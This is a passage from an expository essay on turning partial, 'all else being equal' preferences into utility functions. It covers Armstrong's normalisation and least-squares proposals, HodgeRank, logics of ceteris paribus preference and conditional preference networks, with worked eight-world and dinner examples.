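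This fixes the scale of the chain but makes the value of a step depend on how long the chain could be. If a village can hold at most 1,000 people, its chain has 1,001 worlds, from zero people to 1,000, and one extra person is worth 1/1000. In a civilisation that can hold at most 10^12 people, one extra person is worth 10^-12, so one extra villager counts as much as a billion extra people in the civilisation. Someone who says that n + 1 people is better than n hasn't said anything about this ratio, and few who say it would expect the value of an extra person to depend on the maximum population.

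Armstrong notes that this scaling matches his mean-max normalisation if every world in the chain is reachable. Mean-max normalisation sets the average world to 0 and the best to 1, which for an evenly spaced chain gives the same values up to a constant factor. His *Toy model piece #2* defends one of the rule's stranger effects, which is that an aversion to one world usually outweighs a preference for one world when the two are added. Suppose one preference singles out a best world among eight and is indifferent between the rest, while another singles out a worst world. The first function gives its favourite 1 and every other world −1/7. The second gives its least favourite −7 and every other world 1, so its gap is seven times larger. Armstrong accepts this because an aversion that prevails rules out only one world, whereas a preference for a single favourite would rule out all the others.

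Giving the chains equal lengths doesn't remove the sensitivity to copies either. If we centre the reader's two original chains on zero, C is at 1/6 and Y is at 0. After the two copies of X join the second chain, Y is at 1/4, above C. The top worlds, D and Z, tie at 1/2 before and after, so the copies now change comparisons between worlds in the middle of the chains rather than at the ends.

### From adding utilities to least squares

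In both constructions, each partial preference has its own utility function, and the total is their weighted sum. Armstrong abandoned the sum in *Toy model piece #5* because of a small example. A person has five partial preferences, each of weight 1: A > C, A > B, B > C, B > D and B > E. Each preference gives its better world 1/2, its worse world −1/2 and all other worlds 0. A is the better world in two preferences, so its total is 1. B is the better world in three and the worse world in one, so its total is also 1, even though the person directly compared the two and preferred A. If the person adds B > F, B moves above A.

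The sum gives B a higher value for appearing in many comparisons. It also counts A > C twice, once as a statement and once as an implication of A > B and B > C, which raises the difference between A and C from 1 to 2. Armstrong thought the extra statement should, if anything, reduce the difference, since someone who puts A above C with a weight of only 1 evidently doesn't think the difference is very large.

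His replacement treats each comparison as a spring between two worlds, with a natural length equal to its weight. He calls the method energy minimisation, and statisticians would call it least squares. For the five comparisons, we look for the utilities that make this total as small as possible:

(A − C − 1)² + (A − B − 1)² + (B − C − 1)² + (B − D − 1)² + (B − E − 1)²

Only differences matter, so we can set B = 0. Worlds D and E each occur in one term, which is zero when D = E = −1. Setting the derivatives with respect to A and C to zero gives 2A − C = 2 and 2C − A = −2, so A = 2/3 and C = −2/3.

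Now A is above B, and B is halfway between A and C. The distance from A to C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 that the other two comparisons imply and the 1 that the direct comparison gives.

But C, at −2/3, is above D and E, at −1, although the person never compared C with either of them. The person ranked all three below B by the same margin. C is higher because the person also said A > C with weight 1, which pulls C up towards a distance of exactly 1 from A. Without that comparison, C would also be at −1. The method treats a weight as an exact distance, but a person who says "A is better than C" may mean that the gap is at least that large.

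This reading of weights can reverse a stated comparison. Suppose someone prefers A to B with weight 1, B to C with weight 5 and A to C with weight 1. The ranking A, B, C is consistent with all three preferences. Armstrong's full formula multiplies each squared error by the weight of its preference, so with C = 0 we minimise (A − B − 1)² + 5(B − 5)² + (A − 1)². The result is A ≈ 3.27 and B ≈ 4.55, which ranks B above A. The first two weights imply a difference of 6 between A and C, but the third gives a difference of 1. Minimising the total error across these conflicting differences reverses the order of A and B. The least-squares utility function can therefore fail to be a completion of a set of comparisons even when one exists.

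The weight appears twice in the formula, once as the target distance and once as the importance of reaching it. Armstrong says that these could differ in other agents but usually coincide in people. Because of this double use, the weights of two conflicting answers about the same pair simply subtract. If someone prefers an apple to an orange with weight v today, and the orange to the apple with weight w tomorrow, and no other comparison involves the two, the apple's advantage is (v² − w²)/(v + w) = v − w, which is zero when the weights are equal.

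It is less clear that size and importance match in general. Most people are quite certain that eleven dollars are better than ten, though only slightly. Armstrong's formula would have to give that preference a small weight, so almost any careless answer could override it.

If a partial preference covers several pairs of worlds, the formula averages the squared errors over those pairs before multiplying by the weight. A general statement therefore has no more total influence than a specific one, and it has less influence on any single pair. For example, the statement that more connection is better when needs are met covers two pairs. Suppose the speaker adds an exception of equal weight, that less connection is better in worlds without a safety net. The exception covers only the pair 110 and 100. If no other preference affects that pair, minimising the formula gives 100 a utility 1/3 higher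 than that of 110, so the exception wins. A narrower exception wins by more, and one that covered only a quarter of the general statement's pairs would win by 3/5. People usually intend exceptions to work this way, but the averaging would also favour a slip of the tongue about one pair.

Voting theorists face a similar choice when voters can choose how many pairs to rank. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss let a voter's weight depend on the number of pairs the voter ranks. They prove that a restricted form of majority rule requires the weight to be constant. Armstrong gives no comparable argument for averaging and observes only that partial preferences differ in how many elements they compare.

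The minimum is unique, up to adding a constant, for any group of worlds connected by comparisons. If there are several such groups, nothing determines how high each one should be relative to the others. Armstrong gives them all the same average utility. For example, if the only comparisons are A > C and B > D, then A and B both get 1/2, C and D get −1/2, and E, which is in neither comparison, gets 0. When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that there was no information yet to tell the groups apart. He was also thinking ahead to adding a utility function that does distinguish between them.

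That is a reasonable default for a calculation that someone will correct, but the finished function doesn't show which rankings came from it. In this example, world A scores above D, and a user can't tell that the default produced this ranking.

### Least squares on the eight worlds

With only the two original statements, the eight worlds fall into four unconnected pairs. The two worlds in each pair get utilities of 1/2 and −1/2, so 011 still scores above 101, and changing from sums to least squares makes no difference. Adding the third statement, "needs met is better than unmet, all else equal", at weight 1 connects these pairs. There are then eight comparisons, and one utility function satisfies all of them exactly.

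| World | Two statements, chains centred on zero | Three statements, utilities added | Three statements, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

World 111 is now at the top and 000 at the bottom, and each of the eight stated comparisons has a difference of 1. The function also ranks 011 above 100, although nobody stated this preference. Under this ranking, someone with friends and a good safety net but unmet basic needs counts as better off than someone whose needs are met but who has neither. The third statement would need a weight of more than 2 to put every world where needs are met above every world where they are not.

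The last column counts the ones in each world's name, so U = N + S + G. The speaker valued connection only when needs were met, and a safety net only when they were not, but in U each is worth 1 whether or not needs are met. Changing the weights doesn't restore these conditions, because if needs have weight w, connection a and the net b, then wN + aS + bG fits all the comparisons exactly.

The cause is the third statement, which compares needs met with needs unmet against four backgrounds. Armstrong's single weight makes the difference the same size in all four. Suppose the speaker doesn't care about a safety net when needs are met, or about connection when they are not. Then meeting someone's needs is worth more if they have friends and no net (from 010 to 110) than if they have a net and no friends (from 001 to 101). The statement "all else being equal, needs met is better" is true in both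 cases, since it requires the differences to be positive but not equal.

We can derive five more comparisons, such as 111 over 000, by chaining the eight stated ones. Together, these cover 13 of the 28 pairs. The utility function ranks nine of the other pairs and assigns ties to the remaining six, so the speaker neither stated nor implied more than half of its comparisons.

### What least squares does with a cycle

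Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with weight 1. Let the differences in utility be x = A − B, y = B − C and z = C − A. These always add up to zero, so the total to minimise, (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + (z − 1)², equals x² + y² + z² + 3. The minimum is at x = y = z = 0, so the three worlds have equal utility.

Equal utilities seem a sensible compromise for the cycle, but three worlds would also come out equal if nobody had compared them or if the person considered them equally good. The contradiction shows up only in the total at the minimum, which is 3 for the cycle and 0 in the other cases.

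Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) built a method, now known as HodgeRank, around that leftover quantity in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They meant it for large collections of ratings such as Netflix's, in which 99% of the possible ratings were missing. For each compared pair, they record the average margin between the two items and the number of voters who compared them. They then use least squares to find scores whose differences match the margins as closely as possible, weighting each pair by its number of voters. If each compared pair has one comparison of weight 1, this is Armstrong's calculation. The two calculations differ when the weights vary, because HodgeRank takes the size of a margin and the importance of matching it as separate inputs.

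The scores account for part of the data, and the remainder consists of flows around loops. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data. For Armstrong's five comparisons, the data have squared size 5. The fitted differences are 4/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 14/3, so the remainder has squared size 1/3. For the three-way cycle, the fitted part is 0 and the remainder has squared size 3. The eight comparisons between the eight worlds leave no remainder.

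Preferences can leave a remainder even when they aren't cyclic. Armstrong's five comparisons contain no cycle, but they leave 1/3 because the strengths don't add up. A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, but A is only 1 above C. Jiang and colleagues measure this with the "curl" of a triangle, the sum of the margins around it. Here the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while for the three-way cycle it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. When every margin is 1 or −1, the curl of a triangle has size 1 or 3, and it is 3 exactly when the preferences are cyclic.

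Some cycles contain no triangles. If someone states each step of Armstrong's clockwise ranking of six Australian cities separately, they compare only neighbouring cities, so no three form a triangle. Checking triangles therefore finds no inconsistency, though the preferences run in a circle. Jiang and colleagues call the remainder from such loops harmonic and separate it from the curl part. They imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is then mostly local, so the ranking is reliable between the two groups but not within them. A large harmonic part would make even the broad ranking suspect.

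They call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and they don't assume that inconsistency is an error. Even a single person who judges by several criteria can produce cycles, as the buyer of Christmas ornaments did. Armstrong's method computes the same remainder but discards it. Keeping it would take almost no extra work and would make it possible to tell a contradiction from a tie.

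Jiang and colleagues point out that HodgeRank extends the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up points for each candidate, to data with missing comparisons. Simple addition works when the person has compared every pair with equal weight, because the least-squares scores are then proportional to the sums that Armstrong rejected. For A, B and C alone, adding gives 1, 0 and −1, while least squares gives 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Addition failed in Armstrong's example because B had been compared with four worlds and A with only two.

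The usual way to rank without using strengths is to find the order that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. Voting theorists call this Kemeny optimisation, and it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Least squares only requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each world. That is easy for the few hundred or few thousand items in many ranking problems. But twenty yes/no features would give more than a million worlds, so in practice one would have to write utility as a function of the features instead of listing a value for each world.

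The certificate covers only the comparisons that people made, so even a perfect fit is no evidence about the missing ones. In the eight-world example, the remainder is zero, the best possible result, but 15 of the 28 pairs have no support in what the speaker said.

### A robot that sorts cubes and eggs

Armstrong tried the whole procedure on the sorting robot of *Full toy model for preference learning*, which has a thousand time steps to move red cubes and blue eggs from the belt to their bins. The robot prefers a cube in the correct bin to one in the wrong bin with weight 20, the correct bin to the floor with weight 12, the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12, and the floor to the belt with weight 2. For eggs, each weight is 3 lower. The floor-to-belt weight would then be negative, so Armstrong sets it to zero and treats that preference as absent. The robot also dislikes any object moving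 one step to the right along the belt, with weight 1, including the step that takes it out of the room.

We can check the main result by hand. We set the floor at 0, the correct bin at x and the wrong bin at −x. If a is the weight for one bin over the other and b is the weight for each comparison with the floor, we minimise a(a − 2x)² + 2b(b − x)², which gives x = (a² + b²)/(2a + b). For cubes, a = 20 and b = 12 give 10.46. For eggs, a = 17 and b = 9 give 8.60. Both results match Armstrong's figures and are sensible compromises. For cubes, the comparison between the bins alone would give 10, and the comparisons with the floor alone would give 12.

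The results for eggs on the belt are strange. As an egg moves from left to right through the four belt positions, its utility goes 2, 1, 0, −1, then falls to −2 when the egg leaves the room. Armstrong notes that common sense would start at 0 and end at −4. An egg at the left end of the belt also scores higher than an egg on the floor, which gets 0. The robot has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere, so the two sets of worlds are unconnected, and the rule gives them the same average. This is the same default that put 011 above 101. For cubes, the robot does have a preference between floor and belt, and a cube leaving the room lowers utility by 4.44.

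The damage is limited in this case because the robot can lift objects off the belt at any time before the end, so usually only the penalty for leaving the room affects what it does. Armstrong then removes the belt values by giving the robot a meta-preference, a preference about its own preferences, that only those involving bins should matter. Its weight of 2 is enough to cancel the belt preferences, which have weights of 2 and 1. A second meta-preference, for treating cubes and eggs alike, has weight 1 and moves each weight by 1 towards its counterpart. By the formula above, a correctly placed cube is now worth about 9.84 and an egg about 9.22, so the gap between them is roughly a third of its original size.

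The meta-preference about bins solves the problem only because this robot has it. A robot that cared about the belt would keep the odd values. One more comparison, between an egg on the floor and an egg on the belt, would address the cause by connecting the two groups. This suggests looking for unconnected groups before computing anything, and first asking for comparisons that connect them.

Armstrong also chose all the weights himself. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden at this stage, where an AI system would have to extract both the preferences and the mental models behind them. More broadly, the essay objects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. It argues that in image recognition, large models with little human design eventually outperformed systems built from features that people could understand, and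 that the same might happen with values. The questions about unconnected worlds would remain, because a large model also has to give some answer about pairs that nobody compared, and its default would be harder to see than Armstrong's.

### Worlds that were not on the list

Working through the robot example made Armstrong suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences, and he published another proposal, *A possible preference algorithm*, in April 2021. By 2022 he was working mainly on a different problem. All the constructions above begin with a fixed list of worlds, described by fixed features, but a system that learns more about the world or gains new powers will encounter situations that aren't on the list.

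The robot already faced a small version of this problem when purple cubes and purple eggs appeared on the belt, because its utility function covers only red cubes and blue eggs. Armstrong offered three ways to extend the function. The robot could ignore purple objects, value a purple cube in proportion to how much it resembles a red one, or use the two spare bins for objects in between. All three give the same results for every object the robot had seen before.

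In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes the general task as extending a concept after the model behind it breaks down. One of his examples is a system that gets its reward from pictures of faces. All the smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them, and all the others have "sad". While this holds, it makes no difference whether the reward is for the smile or for the word. Once the system can change the text, the word no longer has to match the expression. Armstrong's group made a test in which a system has to detect that features that had always appeared together no longer do, and then produce several possible meanings of the reward.

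The number of candidates depends on which features count. In another example, each picture has one digit above another, and in the training pictures both are 0 or both are 1. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of each digit could also be used to sort the pictures. Armstrong proposes choosing the features by looking at more pictures, without labels. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the useful division is between upper and lower. If the left half of a digit often changes without the right half, a different division is better.

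He also says in the interview that human values are "clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined full human utility function". This is consistent with the 2019 agenda, whose aim was to construct such a function rather than find an existing one. But the result of the procedure has changed. Least squares gives one function for the worlds on the list, with a default wherever the comparisons don't determine a value. Concept extrapolation keeps several functions that agree on the old worlds and differ on the new ones, at least until there is a reason to choose between them.

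## Logics of "all else being equal"

Logicians studied the phrase "all else being equal" for decades before Armstrong divided worlds into foreground and background. They start with the sentence "p is better than q", where p and q describe states of affairs, such as owning a dog or owning a cat. They then ask which comparisons between worlds would make it true.

### Von Wright's five principles

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright gave rules for manipulating such sentences but no account of the worlds behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five principles:

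1. If p is better than q, then q is not better than p.
2. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r.
3. "p is better than q" means that p without q is better than q without p.
4. A preference for p over "q or r" amounts to a preference for p over q and a preference for p over r. The same holds when the "or" is on the preferred side.
5. If neither p nor q mentions r, then p is better than q exactly when p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r.

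The third principle settles the earlier question about dogs and cats, because it means the speaker is comparing a dog and no cat with a cat and no dog. The fifth, which logicians call amplification, expresses "all else being equal". Applying it to every r in turn splits the comparison into cases in which the rest of the world is the same on both sides.

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate this with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat without them. These preferences are compatible because amplification compares raincoat and umbrella only where the boots are the same.

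Von Wright used the principles to test whether one preference follows from others. Suppose someone thinks that a garden is better than no garden, and that a street without noise is better than one with noise. It follows that they prefer a garden to noise, which by the third principle means that a garden without noise is better than noise without a garden. By amplification, a garden without noise is better than having neither, and having neither is better than noise without a garden. The conclusion then follows by transitivity.

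Bengt Hansson (1968) argued in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* that the principles about "or" have consequences too peculiar to fit the intended meaning of preference. One odd consequence follows from the fourth principle. "Umbrella" is logically equivalent to "umbrella with boots or umbrella without boots", and "raincoat" splits in the same way. The principle therefore turns the preference for the raincoat into four preferences, including one for a raincoat without boots over an umbrella with boots, which is the comparison that amplification was meant to exclude.

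### From worlds to sentences

One can avoid such surprises by starting with a ranking of worlds and defining when it makes the sentence true. Logicians call this "lifting" the ranking from worlds to sentences. Van Benthem and colleagues list eight rules, which combine "every" and "some" in different ways, and add the requirement that all else be equal separately. Three readings are enough to show what is at stake, where a "p-world" is any world in which p is true:

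- Every p-world is better than every q-world.
- For every q-world, some p-world is better.
- A p-world is better than a q-world whenever the two match in all other respects.

In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Sven Ove Hansson (2001) recalls a conversation that illustrates the matched reading. He told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that any round table would be better than any square table that did not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that the worst round table in the shop was better than the best square one.

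The table below shows how much the readings differ in the eight-world example. Each reading is applied first to the unconditional statement "connection is better", and then to that statement together with "needs met is better". The table also gives how many of the 40,320 rankings without ties agree with the statements.

| Reading | Pairs ranked by "connection is better" | Rankings left | Pairs ranked by both statements | Rankings left |
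|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every p-world beats every q-world | 16 | 576 | Contradiction | 0 |
| For every q-world, some p-world is better | 0 | 20,160 | 0 | 10,080 |
| Matched pairs only | 4 | 2,520 | 10 | 280 |

On the first reading, each of the four worlds with connection ranks above each of the four without it. So 010, where someone has friends but no safety net and unmet basic needs, ranks above 101. Read the same way, "Needs met is better" ranks 101 above 010. The two statements contradict each other on the four pairs where one world has met needs but no connection and the other has connection but unmet needs.

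The second reading doesn't commit the speaker to a preference between any particular pair of worlds. With finitely many worlds, it means only that the best worlds all have connection. That can guide someone who can choose any world, but it doesn't help if the best ones are unavailable.

The matched reading ranks 111 over 101, 110 over 100, 011 over 001 and 010 over 000. The statement about needs adds four pairs, and two others follow by transitivity. The ranking cannot contain a cycle, because each comparison places a world with more of the two goods above one with fewer.

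The first reading doesn't always produce contradictions. Suppose we apply it to the original statements about connection and safety nets, each within its own condition, and then add "needs met is better". Together they rank 24 of the 28 pairs consistently, while the matched reading ranks 13. But the extra pairs include 110 over 101 and 100 over 011, and the speaker never said that connection outweighs a safety net or that needs outweigh everything else.

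### Why planners needed matched pairs

In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) wanted to define goals for planning software. They proved that a seemingly natural definition, a state that is always at least as good as its opposite, rules out trade-offs. If a planner has several independent goals of this kind, all worlds that achieve some and miss others must be equally good.

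We can see this in the example by replacing "better" with "at least as good". The goal of meeting needs makes 101 at least as good as 011, and the goal of connection makes 011 at least as good as 101, so the two are tied. By the same argument, 100 and 010 are tied with both. Worlds 101 and 100 differ only in the safety net, which is part of neither goal, yet this makes them equally good. The planner can distinguish only complete success, partial success and complete failure.

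Doyle and colleagues therefore compare matched pairs of worlds. They call p "desired over" q if a world with p and not q is at least as good as a world with q and not p whenever the two worlds agree on everything irrelevant to p and q. A goal is a sentence desired over its negation. Under this definition, independent goals never conflict. If each of two worlds achieves a goal that the other misses, the goals don't determine which world is better.

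Some common planning steps are also unsound under their definition. For example, planners often split the goal of achieving both p and q into two separate goals. This can fail because someone who wants a pair of shoes may prefer no shoes to a single one, so neither shoe is a goal by itself.

The matched reading avoids false trade-offs by leaving many pairs unranked. If there are n yes/no features and each is a goal, the goals rank a pair only when one world meets every goal that the other meets and at least one more. There are 3^n − 2^n such pairs. This is 19 of the 28 pairs for three features, but only about 11% of pairs for ten features and 0.6% for twenty. Matched statements are safe to combine, but they rank a smaller share of pairs as features are added.

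### A list of what stays equal

Van Benthem and colleagues put the list of things held equal into the logic itself. Their basic language has operators for saying that a sentence is true in some world at least as good as the present one, in some strictly better world, or in some world at all. They then attach a set Γ of sentences to each operator, which restricts it to worlds that agree with the present one on every sentence in Γ. The ranking may still compare worlds that disagree on Γ, but those comparisons don't affect the operators.

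The choice of Γ determines how many pairs of worlds a statement ranks. If Γ is empty, "connection is better" ranks 16 pairs. If Γ contains only N, the worlds fall into two groups of four, and the statement ranks 8 pairs, including 110 over 101. If Γ contains N and G, it ranks the 4 matched pairs. If we add S, every world is alone in its group, and the statement ranks no pairs.

Such a list can be used to describe equilibria in game theory. In a two-player game, if Γ records the other player's move, a player's move is a best response when no world in the same group is strictly better for that player. At a Nash equilibrium, this is true for both players, each with their own Γ.

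If Γ is finite, one can translate every formula back into the basic language by going through the groups one at a time, so Γ adds no expressive power. The translation may be very long, though, because n sentences can produce 2^n groups. Van Benthem and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for finite Γ. Seligman and Girard (2011) continued the work for infinite sets in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, but the encyclopedia still listed the general problem as open in 2025.

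Making Γ explicit also explains what went wrong in the boots example. If Γ contains "I have boots", then no group contains both a world with a raincoat and no boots and a world with an umbrella and boots, so the odd preference is vacuously true. If Γ instead contains whatever a sentence doesn't mention, then mentioning the boots removes them from Γ, and the same sentence becomes a claim that the speaker would reject. Van Benthem and colleagues find that transitivity can also fail for this reason when each preference has its own Γ.

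Even a fixed Γ doesn't guarantee transitivity. Suppose a café serves only tea on Sundays, and only beer and coffee on other days. With the day held equal, "coffee is better than tea" and "tea is better than beer" are both true because no day offers both drinks in either pair. It doesn't follow that coffee is better than beer on a Monday. Van Benthem and colleagues require only that the middle option exist in some world, but the argument for transitivity works only if it exists in every group that contains the other two.

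Incomplete preferences cause a more serious problem. The logic expresses "p is better than q" by requiring that, for each p-world, no q-world in the same group is at least as good. In a complete ranking, the p-world must then be strictly better, but in an incomplete one, the two worlds may simply not have been compared. A relation that ranks no two of the eight worlds therefore satisfies both the formula for "connection is better" and the formula for "connection is worse". Van Benthem and colleagues assume completeness here, and they prove that their basic language cannot express "every p-world is better than every q-world" without it. The definition of Doyle and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires the comparison itself to hold.

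### Equal or normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "under normal conditions". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers red wine to white unless they are eating fish. On this reading, the preference for red doesn't cover meals with fish. It would be false on the equality reading, because it would also have to hold when both meals include fish.

The "normal" reading covers only pairs in which both worlds are normal, but the two can differ in any normal way. The "equal" reading covers only pairs that are alike in all other respects, including pairs of abnormal worlds if both are abnormal in the same way.

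Suppose that met needs are the normal condition in the eight-world example. "Connection is better, other things being normal" then ranks 111 and 110 over both 101 and 100. The equality reading shares two of these rankings, 111 over 101 and 110 over 100. The normality reading adds 111 over 100 and 110 over 101, while the equality reading adds 011 over 001 and 010 over 000. The speaker's original statement includes both the condition and "all else equal", so it ranks only the two shared pairs. Armstrong's first definition, with its "reasonable range" of backgrounds, combines the two restrictions in the same way.

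The basic language can express the normality reading if someone can list the normal conditions. Often nobody can, because there are too many or some are unknown. Logicians then need a second ordering of worlds, from more to less normal, which makes a person's preferences depend partly on their beliefs. The equality reading does not need this ordering, but it requires the preference to hold in strange circumstances that the speaker may never have considered.

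### Preferences within a condition

A preference may apply only within some set of worlds. Doyle and colleagues write "p over q given r" for a comparison restricted to worlds where r is true. For example, someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when standing in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. Neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal in general, but wearing it becomes a goal once the rain is certain.

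Gillies takes such local preferences as basic in *A problem about preference*. Suppose an editor asks you to review a paper, and you promise to do it. Among the worlds where you promised, doing the review is better than not doing it. This preference doesn't determine whether reviewing the paper is better in general, or anything about unrelated matters in those worlds, but it is enough to conclude that you ought to do the review.

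Gillies considers a common way to extend local preferences to all worlds. A world "flouts" a preference for b given a if a is true and b is false in it, and otherwise complies with the preference. World w is at least as good as v if w complies with every preference that v complies with. A world where you never promised automatically complies with the preference for keeping your promise if you made one, so it is as good as a world where you kept your promise.

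This gives strange results in the eight-world example. Worlds 111, 110, 011 and 001 satisfy both original statements, and each of the other four violates one. The method ranks 16 pairs, ties 8 and leaves 4 unranked, although the speaker ranked only 4. World 001 again ends up above 101, because a world where needs are unmet cannot violate a preference about what to do when they are met.

Gillies's own objection is about exceptions. Suppose it is better to go to the pub than not, but better to stay away on Sundays. On a Sunday, going complies with the first preference and staying away complies with the second, so the method leaves the two options incomparable. Most people would say that you ought to stay away. One could give priority to the preference with the narrower condition, but which condition is narrower may depend on what you know. Suppose it is better to go if Alex goes, and better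 not to go if Chris goes. Neither condition is narrower than the other. But if you know that Chris goes only when Alex does, the condition about Chris becomes the narrower one.

The system of Doyle and colleagues treats exceptions more strictly. A preference given r also holds given any narrower condition, so the general preference for the pub covers Sundays and contradicts the Sunday exception. The speaker has to limit the general preference to other days. This makes contradictions easier to find, but people rarely list all their exceptions in advance.

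### What counts as "else"

All these definitions must specify which other things to hold fixed. They can't hold everything else fixed, because changing p also changes other sentences that contain it, such as "p and r" in worlds where r is true. Doyle and colleagues hold fixed the elementary sentences on which p and q don't depend. Replacing p with a logically equivalent sentence makes no difference, but choosing different elementary sentences can.

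Suppose we describe the eight worlds by S, G and a new feature M, which is true when N and S have the same value. This description is just as complete, since S and M determine N. But if we hold M and G fixed, changing S also changes N. "Connection is better, all else equal" now ranks 111 over 001, 110 over 000, 011 over 101 and 010 over 100. None of these is among the four pairs it ranked before. N is a more natural feature than M, but the logic contains no information about which features are natural.

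Logical connections between p and q cause another problem. Every holiday in Paris is a holiday in France, so no world has the first without the second. Under Doyle and colleagues' definition, "Paris over France" and "France over Paris" are then both true, because there are no pairs of worlds to compare. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson solves this by dropping "without q" when p implies q. This compares a holiday in Paris with a holiday elsewhere in France, which is what a speaker would normally mean.

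Hansson also compares smaller alternatives instead of complete worlds, and *What is ceteris paribus preference?* suggests selecting the pairs by similarity. This helps when an exact match is impossible. For example, a round table as wide as a square one has 21% less surface, so the two can't match in both width and area. Hansson's criterion of "not significantly different" still allows a comparison, but someone has to decide whether width or area matters more for similarity. The answer may depend on whether the room is small or the family is large.

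Causal connections are harder to handle. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not if only the red is poisoned. Whether all else is equal in that case depends on how it is described. "The red wine is poisoned" is true whichever glass he drinks, so holding it fixed keeps the pair in the domain and makes his stated preference false. "He drinks poison" is true only if he chooses the red, so holding it fixed removes the pair, and the case no longer contradicts his preference.

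One reply is to compare only worlds that could actually occur. Doyle and colleagues allow this restriction, but it can leave a statement with no worlds to rank. If living near friends always meant giving up the safety net, no two possible worlds would differ in connection alone. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), whose work the encyclopedia describes, instead compare the nearest world where p is true with the nearest where it is false, and let other features change as needed. The resulting preference is for connection together with its consequences, so it may change if rents fall.

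In 1994, Doyle and Wellman offered a more flexible approach, which the encyclopedia calls contextual equivalence. It divides worlds into groups separately for each comparison, depending on the propositions compared. A comparison of wines could therefore hold the meal fixed but let the risk of poisoning vary. Liu, in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference*, likewise argues that a flat set of sentences has too little structure. Both proposals still require someone to decide what stays fixed. But writing that decision down improves on the bare phrase "all else being equal", because two people who disagree about whether the rent was supposed to stay the same can then see where they disagree.

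## Conditional preference networks

The scheme of Boutilier and colleagues requires a person to decide in advance what each preference depends on. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph of the features with a small table for each one. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preferred value of the second may change with the value of the first. The tables contain ceteris paribus statements of the matched kind, so each statement compares worlds that differ in a single feature. The graph stores these statements compactly and, if it has the right shape, allows fast reasoning with them.

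### Parents and tables

For each feature X, the person names its parents, the features that can affect which value of X they prefer. They then fill in a table with one row for each combination of parent values, and in each row they rank the values of X from best to worst.

Naming the parents amounts to a claim of conditional preferential independence. Let u be an assignment of values to the parents of X, and let y1 and y2 be any two assignments to the features other than X and its parents. For any two values x1 and x2 of X, independence requires that

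x1 u y1 ≽ x2 u y1 exactly when x1 u y2 ≽ x2 u y2.

So once the parents' values are fixed, the order of x1 and x2 doesn't depend on any other variable. A row that ranks x1 above x2 covers every pair of worlds that have the parent values u and differ only in whether X is x1 or x2.

A feature with k yes/no parents has 2^k rows in its table. With twenty yes/no features and at most two parents each, the person fills in at most 80 rows, whereas sorting the million worlds would take around 20 million comparisons. Each row then covers at least 131,072 pairs of worlds. This reduction comes entirely from the independence claims, which nobody can check pair by pair. As with Armstrong's "reasonable range" of backgrounds, a person may be wrong about unusual cases, but here the claim is at least explicit. Someone who finds an exception can add the feature responsible for it as another parent, which doubles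 the number of rows in that table if the feature is yes/no.

### Soup and wine

The standard example is a dinner with two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. They prefer white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine.

| Feature | Condition | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | none | fish over vegetable |
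| Wine | fish soup | white over red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red over white |

These three rows are enough to rank all four dinners:

fish soup and white wine ≻ fish soup and red wine ≻ vegetable soup and red wine ≻ vegetable soup and white wine.

The first and last steps come from the wine table. The middle step comes from the soup table, because both dinners have red wine. The diner never compared the dinner of fish soup and red wine with the dinner of vegetable soup and white wine, but their order follows by transitivity.

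In the middle step, a dinner with the wrong wine ranks above a dinner with the wrong soup. The diner didn't say that soup matters more than wine, but in a CP-net a violated preference for a parent is worse than a violated preference for one of its children. Boutilier and colleagues add a main course to the dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. The net now ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The exception is meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner has the wrong soup for meat and the wrong wine for that soup, while the second has only the wrong main course. The tables don't determine whether two smaller faults are worse than one larger fault.

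### Flips and sweeps

Reasoning with a CP-net uses improving flips, each of which changes one feature of a world to a value that the feature's table ranks higher, given the values of its parents in that world. One world dominates another if a sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first. If the net's graph has no directed cycles, this happens exactly when the first world ranks higher in every complete ranking that agrees with the tables. If neither world dominates the other, some of these rankings put the first higher and others put the second higher.

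A sequence may have to change a feature several times. In one of the paper's examples, five yes/no features form a chain, each the parent of the next. The first is better at 1, the second and third should equal their parents, and the fourth and fifth should differ from theirs. World 11111 dominates 01010, but the only sequence takes nine flips:

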